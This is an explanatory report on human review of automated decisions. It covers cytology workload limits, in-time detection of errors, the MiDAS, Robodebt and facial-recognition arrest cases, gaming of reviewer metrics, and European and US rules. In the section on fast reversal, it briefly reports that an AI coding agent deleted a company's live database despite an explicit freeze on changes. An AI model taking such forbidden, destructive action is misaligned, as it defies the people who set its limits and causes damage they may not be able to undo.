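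Others think that a single limit holds good readers back. Bredt told Paxton that some laboratory directors considered the limit of 100 arbitrary and believed that some technicians worked well at higher rates, perhaps better, because they got into a rhythm. That could be true of particular people, but it would take a large rescreen to show it. The technicians in Indianapolis, who were chosen to include a fast reader, all reported fewer abnormalities when they sped up.

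Gary Gill, a consultant in the field, accepted that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but argued in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) that changing the number was not enough. For instance, Birdsong expected vaccination against papillomavirus to make abnormal slides rarer, so technicians could miss a larger share of them while working at the same pace.

Enforcement was weak as well. Bredt said in 2010 that he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own technicians reading too many slides. Whenever he found a breach with his calculator, the laboratory was completely surprised. Staff would check that nobody had read more than 100 slides in a day but not adjust the limit for the hours worked, so they would miss a technician who read 60 slides in four hours, when the limit was 50. The remedy is expensive because the laboratory has to rescreen everything the technician read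 that day. Software can prevent most breaches by blocking technicians from signing out more cases once they reach the limit, as Pantanowitz and colleagues described in 2008.

### Proposals to change the count

In November 2016, Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with individual weights for each technician. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had timed 102 technicians at work. Each technician would start with the median time for each kind of review, and the imaging system would then update the weights based on that person's work over the previous two to four weeks. The weights would have to stay within a set range, for example between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the timing study.

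This would suit people who are naturally quick or slow, but if the weights depend only on a technician's recent times, someone who starts to hurry will get a higher limit a few weeks later. A technician whose time for a field-only slide fell from 2.4 minutes to 1.8 could go from 200 slides a day to 267. The set range would reduce this risk without removing it, so any such scheme needs to test the technician's accuracy before it raises a limit.

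The timing study also found that the median full search took close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the legal limit. This supports the limit less than it seems to, because the technicians had worked under it for years.

Gutierrez presented the proposal to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee, which advised the government on laboratory rules. The health secretary terminated the committee on 31 March 2025 (CLIAC, 2025). The federal limit is still 100, and the fixed weights still apply.

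The workload limits now apply to AI-assisted screening too. In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system. Its neural network searches a digital image of the slide and shows the technician a gallery of 30 suspicious cells or clusters, with up to 30 more on request. The technician must look at the whole gallery, may examine the rest of the image, and should go back to the glass slide if in doubt. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) counts a gallery review as 0.5, a review of the glass slide as 1 and both as 1.5, so a technician can read up to 200 cases a day.

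In Hologic's trial, reviewers using Genius detected 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers, compared with 77.9% using the older ThinPrep system and 74.0% with a microscope alone. They also raised about 24 more false alarms per 1,000 slides without such disease than they did with the microscope.

In the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the median review times of the 12 technicians ranged from 46 to 148 seconds and had almost no relation to how many abnormal slides they caught. The fastest technician caught 92.3%, while the slowest caught 98.0% but correctly cleared only 72.6% of the normal slides. The technicians chose their own pace, so this doesn't show that any of them could safely go faster. Between 31% and 39% of the slides were abnormal, about three or four times the share in Indianapolis. The technicians also fitted the study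 around other work, so, as in 2003, nobody tested what happens to accuracy over a full day of 200 cases.

New York State has had a stricter rule than the federal one. It limits technicians to 80 cervical slides a day, though a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for someone with enough experience and documented accuracy to justify it. In *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), the New York State Department of Health proposed in August 2026 to raise the limit to 100 and abolish the special approvals. Directors would still have to set personal limits and reassess them every six months, or every three months in a technician's first year with an imaging system. But a technician would no longer need a record of accuracy to go from 80 to 96, and directors would have to rely on the 10% rescreen to identify who should stay at 80.

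### What other fields can copy

Other offices could easily copy this method of counting. If a full review takes eight minutes and a check of the passages highlighted by a tool takes two, an office could count the check as a quarter of a case, and a case that needs both as one and a quarter. It should take those times from a speed test and track the share of cases that get a full review, since that share fell in both timing studies as people sped up. The laboratories' practice of prorating by hours spent on review would suit any office where reviewers have other duties.

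Linking a reviewer's permitted pace to measured accuracy is also worth copying, but accuracy should be measured with seeded cases or a blind re-review of far more than 10% of one person's approvals. Otherwise nearly everyone will end up with the maximum permitted pace, as Bredt found in the laboratories.

The specific limit for cervical slides doesn't transfer to other kinds of review. Those slides are fairly uniform, so an average of 4.8 minutes each is meaningful. But the same limit covers thyroid cytology samples, which Ann Moriarty, a pathologist Paxton interviewed, regards as entirely different work. Benefit claims vary far more than cervical slides, and a daily limit on them would reward reviewers for choosing short files. Radiology has no comparable legal limit because there isn't enough evidence on where to set one.

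Laboratories can also find their mistakes more easily. A biopsy often follows an abnormal slide, laboratories keep old slides, and a patient with cancer usually comes to a doctor's attention. But someone wrongly refused a benefit may disappear from the records. An insurer or benefits office could still copy part of the look-back by re-examining a claimant's earlier refusals whenever an appeal or new application succeeds.

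The limit on slides is legally binding, and an inspector can order a laboratory to redo a day's work. A manager who sets a limit can raise it in the first busy week, unless someone outside the review team has to approve any increase.

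## Catching errors before they can no longer be undone

If a laboratory's rescreen finds abnormal cells on a cervical slide, the patient has lost only a little time, because the laboratory hasn't sent out the first result yet. The five-year look-back at earlier slides may reveal the same kind of miss when the patient already has cancer. A detection rate that includes every error eventually found would count both catches equally.

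### From the decision to its reversal

In the hypothetical timeline below, software wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit. The landlord will evict the tenant on day 60 unless payments have resumed.

| Event | Caught in time | Caught too late |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides to stop the benefit | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Decision takes effect: the first payment is missing | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Point of no return: eviction | Avoided | Day 60 |
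| Reviewer detects the error | Day 20 | Day 75 |
| Office reverses the decision and pays the arrears | Day 25 | Day 80 |

The detection delay is the time from the wrong decision to its discovery, here 20 or 75 days. The point of no return is when the decision's main harm becomes irreversible. For example, arrears paid on day 80 replace the lost money but do not restore the lost home. The in-time detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch before the point of no return.

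Reversing a decision also takes time. This office needs five days to restore a benefit, so the working deadline for finding the error is day 55. A reviewer who finds it on day 57 can't prevent the eviction.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends that an organisation first specify when errors must be detected, then test whether its staff can detect them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies AI programs that carry out long tasks, lists detection delay and effects that remain after recovery as worth measuring.

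In the running example, reviewers who spend eight minutes per case catch 346 of the week's 400 errors, or 86%. If they catch 30% of those 346 after the point of no return, they catch 242 in time, an in-time detection rate of 61%. The other 158 people suffer the main harm, 54 because reviewers missed the error and 104 because they caught it too late. An ordinary accuracy report would count those 104 late catches as successes.

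To calculate the rate, an organisation has to record when each reversal took effect and when the decision could no longer be undone. The file often already contains a suitable date for the second, such as the day a payment leaves or an operation is due. If that time is uncertain, an early estimate is safer. Seeded cases can have deadlines too, as long as they wait in the same queue as real ones.

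The average detection delay is a poor substitute for the in-time rate because it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. If reviewers catch the 346 errors after an average of two days and the other 54 come to light a year later, the average delay rises from two days to 51. The in-time rate counts undiscovered errors as failures from the start, although their number has to be estimated.

### Harm that builds up and harm that arrives at once

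A wrongly stopped benefit does more harm each week. If h is the harm per week, u is the average number of weeks that a caught error stands, and v is the average for a missed one, then

expected harm = Np × h × (du + (1 − d)v)

Here Np is the number of wrong decisions and d is the share that reviewers eventually catch. Suppose each of the 400 errors wrongly stops a claimant's benefit. Reviewers correct 346 after two weeks, and the other 54 last 26 weeks, until the next routine renewal. Together, the claimants lose 2,096 weeks of benefit. Correcting the caught errors after one week instead of two would reduce the total to 1,750. Catching half of the 54 missed errors after two weeks would instead reduce it to 1,448.

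An irrevocable payment or an arrest does most of its harm at once. If H is that harm and d* is the in-time detection rate, then

expected harm = Np × H × (1 − d*)

With a d* of 61%, 158 of the 400 errors do their full harm. Catching half of the missed errors would reduce this only to 139, since reviewers would catch 30% of those too late. Catching the same 346 errors as now, but all in time, would reduce it to 54. So in this example it is better to check for wrong payments earlier and to search more thoroughly for wrongly stopped benefits.

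Many decisions do both kinds of harm. A tenant whose benefit is stopped loses money every week and then loses their home on day 60. An arrest does harm immediately, and each day in jail adds to it. In such cases the two formulas can be added, with h and H in the same units.

### How careful review can come too late

Spending more time on each case raises the detection rate but delays the cases behind it in the queue. Suppose the week's 10,000 decisions all arrive on Monday morning and reviewers have 1,333 hours, spread evenly over five days. After midday on Wednesday, 6,000 of the decisions can no longer be undone, and the rest can't be undone after Friday evening. Errors are equally common in both groups.

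| Way of working | Errors caught | Caught in time | In-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes each, random order | 253 | 253 | 63% |
| 8 minutes each, random order | 346 | 242 | 61% |
| 8 minutes each, earliest deadline first | 346 | 311 | 78% |
| 6.7 minutes for urgent cases, then 10 for the rest | 342 | 342 | 85% |

Reviewers finish every case by midday on Wednesday if they spend four minutes on each, but if they spend eight, they have reached only half of the urgent cases by then. At eight minutes a case, they catch 93 more errors over the week but 11 fewer in time to undo them.

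Taking the urgent cases first raises the in-time rate to 78% without any extra hours, but reviewers still can't finish 1,000 of the urgent cases by the deadline. If they shorten the urgent reviews just enough to finish them all and spend the remaining hours on the other cases, they catch almost as many errors as before, all of them in time.

Strict deadline order works badly when reviewers have far more cases than they can handle. They may keep picking up cases with an hour left and finishing each one slightly late. Cases that can no longer be reviewed in time should move behind those that can, unless their harm is still growing. Cases without a deadline need a latest review date, or they may never be reviewed.

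### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency had been under financial strain. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% in the recession, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024).

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that Michigan's unemployment agency had made about 50,000 fraud findings by August 2015. The state had confirmed that more than 20,000 were false and was still reviewing others. Of the findings that no person had reviewed, 93% were wrong. MiDAS, the agency's automated system, also searched six years of old claims, so some people faced accusations about benefits they had received in 2007.

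The system was involved in about 2,200 fraud findings a month for 23 months. That figure measures throughput and would have been the same whether the findings were right or wrong.

The best time to catch the errors was before the agency demanded or seized any money. But the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

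Appeals gave the agency a second chance to catch errors. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a state audit from February 2016, which found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. When 92% of appeals succeed, a few dozen are reason enough to suspend the system and check a random sample, even though appeals can't supply an error rate for the whole queue. Another audit found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time, so the agency lost much of the warning that appeals could have provided.

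Claimants sued in 2015. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) announced a $20 million agreement seven years later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The system had accused roughly 40,000 people, of whom about 8,100 were listed as eligible, according to the AI Incident Database. That is an average of about $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, as Michigan Public (2022) also reported, so people who lost money earlier could not recover it through the settlement.

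The delay was different in Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, says the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. *Accountability and justice* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of those people for almost A$752 million.

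Critics had identified the problem with the government's method of calculating debts about three years before the government stopped using it. Better reviewers could have stopped individual notices, but only ministers or senior officials could end the scheme. An organisation that tracks how long errors take to detect should therefore also track the time from detection to reversal, and name the person who can suspend the software when a pattern of errors appears.

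### An arrest after a match that a detective had checked

In 2025, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran a photo from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a facial recognition program. The program returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. The West Fargo police passed the result on to police in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating bank fraud.

A Fargo detective then checked the match by comparing surveillance video of the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). But the detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance images through the program, as the police chief admits in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The program had matched only the photo on the fake card, which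 may not have shown the person using it.

According to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, a judge signed the warrant on 1 July, and police arrested Lipps on 14 July. On 12 December, prosecutors told the detective that the defence had produced evidence in Lipps's favour. Lipps says the evidence was bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The charges were dropped on 23 December, and Lipps left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest.

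The detective could have caught the error before asking for the warrant by finding out whether Lipps had ever been in North Dakota. Even after the judge signed it, a second investigator could have prevented the arrest during the next 13 days. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked her whereabouts.

The match may not account for all 163 days. Lipps's own complaint says she was in jail in Tennessee while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, and that she had lost her home and car by the time of her release, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Lipps is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million, and the city has asked the court to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026)).

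The police chief has since banned the use of West Fargo's system and ordered that a commander receive all facial recognition identifications each month. A monthly check may reveal bad habits, but an arrest made 13 days after the warrant could easily happen before the check does. The department had no easy way of learning that someone was in custody on its warrant, so it is also considering checking the jail booking list daily, which could shorten a wrongful detention but not prevent one.

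In Britain, two people are supposed to check each match from the national police database. According to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator compares the images, and an investigating officer then reviews the match along with the other evidence. In January 2026, police nevertheless arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly ten hours.

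Thames Valley Police said officers based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the match. Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger than him, and that the officers who came to interview him had already realised from the pictures that he was the wrong man (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). If so, an equally careful comparison of the two pictures a day earlier would have prevented the arrest. The EDPS notes that a system that flags people for arrest can do harm even when officers release them after a human assessment.

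Official figures on British facial recognition mostly measure speed and volume. The Home Office's *Fact Sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) reports that South Wales Police had cut the time to answer an officer's request from around fourteen days to minutes. The 2025 factsheet reports more than 25,000 searches a month and gives several examples of quick arrests, but no count of wrongful arrests. A policing minister had earlier urged forces to exceed 200,000 searches by a set date (Police Professional's *Police urged to double AI-enabled facial recognition searches*).

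In November 2026, UK police inspectors reported that some investigators had acted on possible facial recognition matches without making enough other enquiries, and that some hadn't known a match was only a lead (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising the Guardian). Now that a match takes minutes instead of two weeks, an investigator could spend a day checking an alibi and still be much faster than before.

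### Payments that arrive in ten seconds

Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required euro-area banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to let customers send instant ones too, which must arrive within ten seconds at any hour. A fraudster can pass the money on just as quickly, so it may be impossible to recover before a reviewer has opened the case.

The ten-second limit covers only speed, so a bank could meet it on every transfer while letting every fraudulent one through. The regulation therefore also requires the bank, before the payment, to compare the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account and warn of any mismatch. This catches some false invoices and typing errors, but it doesn't help a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay a correctly named account.

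UK law now gives banks more time to investigate suspicious payments. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, a bank may delay a sterling payment within the UK if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is committing fraud. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and decide whether to make the payment by the end of the fourth. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and it is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

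Four days is ample time for an eight-minute review, but the software has only seconds to decide which payments to hold. The in-time detection rate is therefore the share of fraudulent payments that the software holds multiplied by the share of those that reviewers recognise. If the software holds 70% of fraudulent payments and reviewers recognise 86% of those, the bank stops about 60% of the fraudulent payments. Giving reviewers more time can't raise that rate above 70%.

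Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. Many customers can now get their money back from the firms, although the payment itself is no easier to recover.

### Remedies and what they cost

Reviewing decisions before they take effect prevents both kinds of harm, but it makes everyone wait. Suppose the office in the running example could catch its 104 late errors in time by holding all 10,000 decisions for an extra day. About 96 people would wait a day for each error caught. If the office could use a risk score to pick out 500 cases containing 60% of the late errors, it could hold only those, and about eight people would wait for each error caught.

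A holding period also requires reviewers who have time to check the cases before it ends. If the cases sit untouched for four days and then go through, the hold has delayed the correct decisions without stopping any of the wrong ones.

Some decisions can take effect in stages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, would let a program block a suspicious internet address without human approval, provided the block expires automatically. Likewise, a program could install a repair on a few machines first, provided it can automatically restore the old version. A benefits office could reduce a disputed payment by a tenth instead of stopping it, and the police could ask a suspect for an alibi before making an arrest. The drawback is that someone committing fraud would keep receiving most of the money for longer, and a guilty suspect would be warned before the arrest.

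Another remedy is to keep paying a benefit until an appeal is decided. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state ended their payments. If, for example, 20% of appeals are justified, the office pays four weeks of benefit wrongly for every week it pays rightly. If it never recovers the overpayments, the policy is worthwhile when a week without income harms an eligible family more than four times as much as a week's overpayment costs the public. If it recovers half of them, the threshold falls to twice as much.

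That protection depends on people receiving adequate notice. Many of those accused in Michigan didn't learn of the accusation in time, so payments that required an appeal would have helped them little. Continuing payments automatically until a reviewer has confirmed the decision would be safer, although it costs more.

Fast reversal is usually the least disruptive remedy, since it delays nobody whose case was decided correctly. It requires someone on duty with the authority to reverse a decision, and a way to reach whoever is carrying it out. Lipps stayed in jail for 12 days after prosecutors told the detective about the new evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends drills that measure how long it takes to halt a system. It also describes an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite an explicit freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a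 backup, but there is no comparable way to restore time someone has spent in jail.

### When waiting does the harm

Delay can do more harm than the errors it prevents. The British factsheet describes an attack on a vulnerable woman by men who had forced their way into her home. Facial recognition identified a man within ten minutes, and police arrested him within 24 hours, which let them protect the victim early. A two-day hold on every match would have left her at risk. Delay can also harm patients who need urgent treatment and families without food.

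Holding every case is justified, roughly, when the hold prevents more harm than the wait causes. If 4% of decisions are wrong and the hold lets reviewers catch 86% of those before they do permanent harm, it saves one person in 29. The hold is then justified only if a wrong decision does more than 29 times as much harm as the wait does to an average person. Losing a home is probably more than 29 times as bad as waiting a day, but a misdirected letter isn't. If the software were wrong in only 1% of cases, the threshold would be about 116 times.

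When one verdict is much easier to undo than the other, an office can let that one take effect immediately and hold the other for review. In WISeR, the Medicare pilot, only refusals have to wait for a clinician. For bank transfers, an office would usually hold the suspicious payment, because a payment can still be sent after a delay but may be impossible to recover if it was stolen.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats individual approval as impossible when a decision must be made in less time than a competent person needs to review it. In those cases, the paper proposes that software act only in ways that can be undone and within limits that a named person has set in advance. People then audit a sample afterwards. The paper also predicts that, at high volume, such audits would catch more errors than individual approval, because people who must approve every action stop checking. Nobody has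 tested this prediction directly.

The table below applies the same comparison to the decisions in this section.

| Can the main harm be undone? | Time before the point of no return | Kind of review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, quickly and cheaply | Any | Immediate effect, with a random sample checked afterwards | Invoice sent to the wrong department |
| Partly, but it grows while the error stands | Days or weeks | Payments continue until a reviewer confirms the decision; most urgent cases first | Stopped benefit |
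| No | Longer than a proper review takes | Full review of every case before it takes effect, in order of deadline | Arrest after a facial recognition match |
| No | Too short, but the organisation can extend it | Hold on suspicious cases, with review during the hold | Instant bank transfer |
| No | Too short, and nobody can extend it | Software takes only temporary steps; a person makes any permanent decision | Urgent refusal of medical treatment |

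## Guarding the figures against gaming and showing that review took place

An office can raise its in-time detection rate by catching errors sooner or by recording later points of no return. Most measures of review can be gamed in a similar way, and people are more likely to do so when their pay, promotion or contract depends on the result.

### When only speed earns a reward

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the underlying problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it, but it also discourages work on the other tasks, since time spent on them means giving up some of the bonus. If the employer needs both kinds of work and can measure only one, a flat salary may get better results than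 a bonus.

A reviewer's two tasks are closing cases and looking for errors. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and earns 50 cents per case on top of a salary. The software is wrong in 4% of cases, and detection follows the curve in the running example.

| | Eight minutes per case | Two minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 60 | 240 |
| Daily bonus | $30 | $120 |
| Errors caught | 2.1 | 3.8 |
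| Errors missed | 0.3 | 5.8 |

Paying for caught errors instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who skims also catches more errors per hour. At $20 per catch, the careful reviewer would earn about $42 a day and the hasty one about $76.

Deducting money for missed errors would at least give reviewers a reason to be careful. A deduction of about $16 per missed error would cancel the $90 a day that a reviewer gains by spending two minutes on each case instead of eight. But the employer learns only about the misses that a re-review finds. If supervisors re-review 6% of approvals, the deduction has to be about $270 for each miss they find. A reviewer who skimmed all day would then lose nothing on about 70% of days and more than two days' bonus on the others. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers want extra pay for bearing that sort of risk. That makes strong incentives based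 on an unreliable measure expensive, and dropping the 50-cent bonus would cost the employer less.

They also suggest putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A claims office could set an output target for staff who check forms for missing signatures, and pay a fixed salary to those who judge medical evidence.

The reward doesn't have to be money. Robodebt staff had targets for the number of debt notices, and Debby Day's managers at Cigna ordered her to reach a productivity score. The EDPS reports that employment advisers in Poland could override a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even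 when nobody had stated those interests.

None of this is a reason to stop recording speed. Managers can plan staffing from the team's total without scoring individuals on it.

### How people game each figure

| Shortcut | Figure it improves | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | Throughput | Long files wait longest, or reviewers keep returning them to the queue |
| Approving in bursts | Throughput | Runs of approvals a few seconds apart, often near the end of a shift |
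| Leaving a file open | Time per case | Long stretches without activity, times just over the minimum, or recorded hours that exceed the shift |
| Learning to spot seeded cases | Detection rate | Reviewers catch a much larger share of seeded errors than of real ones |
| Overturning at random | Overturn rate | Vague reasons, and re-reviewers find that most of the overturns were wrong |
| Guessing what the auditor will say | Agreement with the auditor | Verdicts change when the auditor does, or an outside panel disagrees with both |

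Choosing easy cases can make an ordinary reviewer look exceptional. If easy cases take three minutes and hard ones take eight, a reviewer who takes only easy cases completes 20 an hour, while a colleague with an even mix completes about 11. The simplest remedy is to have the system assign each case and to require reviewers to give a reason when they pass one on.

An average review time can hide bursts of rapid approvals. Suppose a reviewer completes 120 cases in eight hours, an average of four minutes each. The log might show that the reviewer approved 100 of them in ten minutes and spent over 23 minutes on each of the other 20. A burst can be innocent, since some people read several files and then sign them off together, so the auditor should check whether the reviewer had opened the documents beforehand.

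Setting a minimum time per case may stop bursts of quick decisions but encourages reviewers to leave files open while they do something else. A reviewer with several files open at once may record 11 hours of review in an eight-hour shift.

Reviewers can learn to recognise seeded cases if the organisation reuses them, and anyone who learns the set can prepare for it. The organisation should therefore keep the cases confidential and replace them regularly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the paper on AI in software security, gives similar advice about the known flaws that testers use to measure a checker.

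Random overturning is hard to detect from the log alone. If reviewers overturn 4% of the example's 10,000 decisions at random, they change 400, of which only 16 were wrong. Their overturn rate matches the software's wrong-decision rate, but they have missed 384 errors and created 384 new ones. Re-reviewing 50 of the overturns would expose this, because only about two would be justified.

Well-meant rules can encourage this behaviour. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. If an organisation responds by setting a quota for overturns, reviewers will meet it whether or not the software is wrong that often. The quota also becomes harder to meet honestly as the software improves.

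Agreement with an auditor is a weak score because, when 4% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything still agrees with a perfect auditor 96% of the time. A better measure counts agreement separately for the cases the software got right and those it got wrong. Reviewers may also learn an individual auditor's habits, such as always rejecting letters from a certain clinic, and copy them. Rotating auditors and sending some cases to a panel make copying them less useful.

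Managers can also game the figures by reclassifying serious errors as minor, leaving disputed cases out of the count or scheduling the re-review for a quiet week. To prevent this, the organisation should settle its definitions before the measurement period begins and have someone outside the team draw the sample.

### Ranking reviewers on a few errors

A ranking can be badly wrong even when nobody games it. Suppose 20 reviewers would each catch 63% of errors in the long run, and each receives ten seeded cases. By luck alone, the highest score will typically be nine out of ten and the lowest will be three. A manager who praises the top scorer and disciplines the bottom one is responding to chance, and the order will probably be quite different next time.

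The organisation would need well over 200 seeded cases per reviewer to distinguish one who catches 63% of errors from one who catches 50%. At two cases a week, that would take more than two years, and the software and the cases will probably have changed by then.

A partial remedy is to pull each score towards the team's average, and to pull harder when the score rests on few cases. If a reviewer catches x of n seeded errors and the team's average is m, the adjusted rate is

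(x + wm) / (n + w)

The weight w depends on how much reviewers' true rates differ. If those rates average 63% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, w is about 22. A score of three out of ten then becomes 53%, and nine out of ten becomes 71%. The adjusted rates are still uncertain, and they don't correct for some reviewers receiving harder cases than others.

Individual results are still useful for training. If all three errors a reviewer missed involve misread dates, a supervisor can address that in training without knowing the reviewer's rank. A few errors are too little evidence for decisions about pay or discipline, unless the log also shows something like approvals of unopened files.

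### Records that an outsider can check

A court or regulator usually has to judge reviews from records, long after they took place. Job descriptions and written procedures show what the organisation intended. To find out what reviewers did, an outsider needs at least the following.

- The distribution of time per case, including the share of reviews that took only a few seconds. The average won't do, for the reason that the burst of 100 approvals illustrates.
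- A log of which documents the reviewer opened and when. An opened document may still have gone unread, but an approval without opening the file is strong evidence against a real review.
- The reviewer's own verdict, with its time, if the reviewer recorded one before seeing the software's answer, and the final verdict as well. An auditor can then count how often people abandoned a correct answer for the software's wrong one.
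- The detection rate on seeded cases, with the number of cases and the confidence interval.
- The overturn rate beside a measured wrong-decision rate. If the overturn rate is lower, reviewers must have missed at least the difference.

The third record is more likely to help an auditor than the reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's, and Green cites research in which this improved decisions. But in the study of heartbeat recordings described earlier, people who gave their own answer first did worse in the final block than those who didn't.

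*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (July 2026) also lists seven conditions for effective review, with indicators for each. The last column below adds a way each indicator could mislead.

| Condition | Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors caught without the software's help | Reviewers may do worse once they see the software's answer |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue | A median can hide a large minority of very short reviews |
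| Information | Audit of decision records for missing fields | A complete record may contain wrong or unread information |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record, and rate of disagreement | Reviewers may enter a quick guess to reach the next screen |
| Vigilance | Seeded errors caught over time, and overturn rate compared with the software's error rate | Random overturns can make the two rates match |
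| Independence from the team that builds or runs the software | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | A separate department may still have the same output targets |
| Authority to halt the software | Time taken to stop it in drills | Staff may hesitate to stop it in a real case |

The paper is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether organisations that score well on its indicators catch more errors. It is still a better starting point than a written policy, because most of the indicators can show that a review is failing.

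It also proposes dividing the share of the software's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently seeded errors that they miss, to help audit seeded tests. If blind re-review shows that reviewers miss 61% of the software's errors but only 49% of seeded ones, the ratio is about 1.2. A ratio above 1 may mean that reviewers tend to overlook the same things as the software, that they recognised some of the seeded cases, or that those cases were too easy. The auditor would have to look at the files to find out which.

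### What European and UK rules require

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

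Article 22 doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision outside its scope. European data protection authorities have since advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", in guidance that Green quotes. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A lender can therefore still fall under Article 22 even with an employee at the end of the process. Neither the article nor the ruling sets a detection rate for that employee.

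Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that the Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15 requires developers to declare the system's accuracy, so a buyer may receive an accuracy figure for the software but none for the people checking it.

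The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. An organisation can check the consolidated Act for the date that now applies to its system.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. The UK regulator, the ICO, confirms that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

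The ICO's audit toolkit goes further than these laws on measurement, with target accuracy rates, tolerances and sampling plans. It also recommends that organisations report test results to senior management, give reviewers manageable caseloads and check the work of outside firms that review on their behalf. If accuracy falls below the tolerance, the organisation could return to manual decisions. But the toolkit is guidance, and its accuracy targets mainly concern the system's output, so an organisation could meet them without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch. The ICO's optional "mystery shopping" comes closer to testing the reviewers.

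### Colorado, California and the insurers

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, drops that law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. People will have the right to request "meaningful human review" after an unfavourable decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill.

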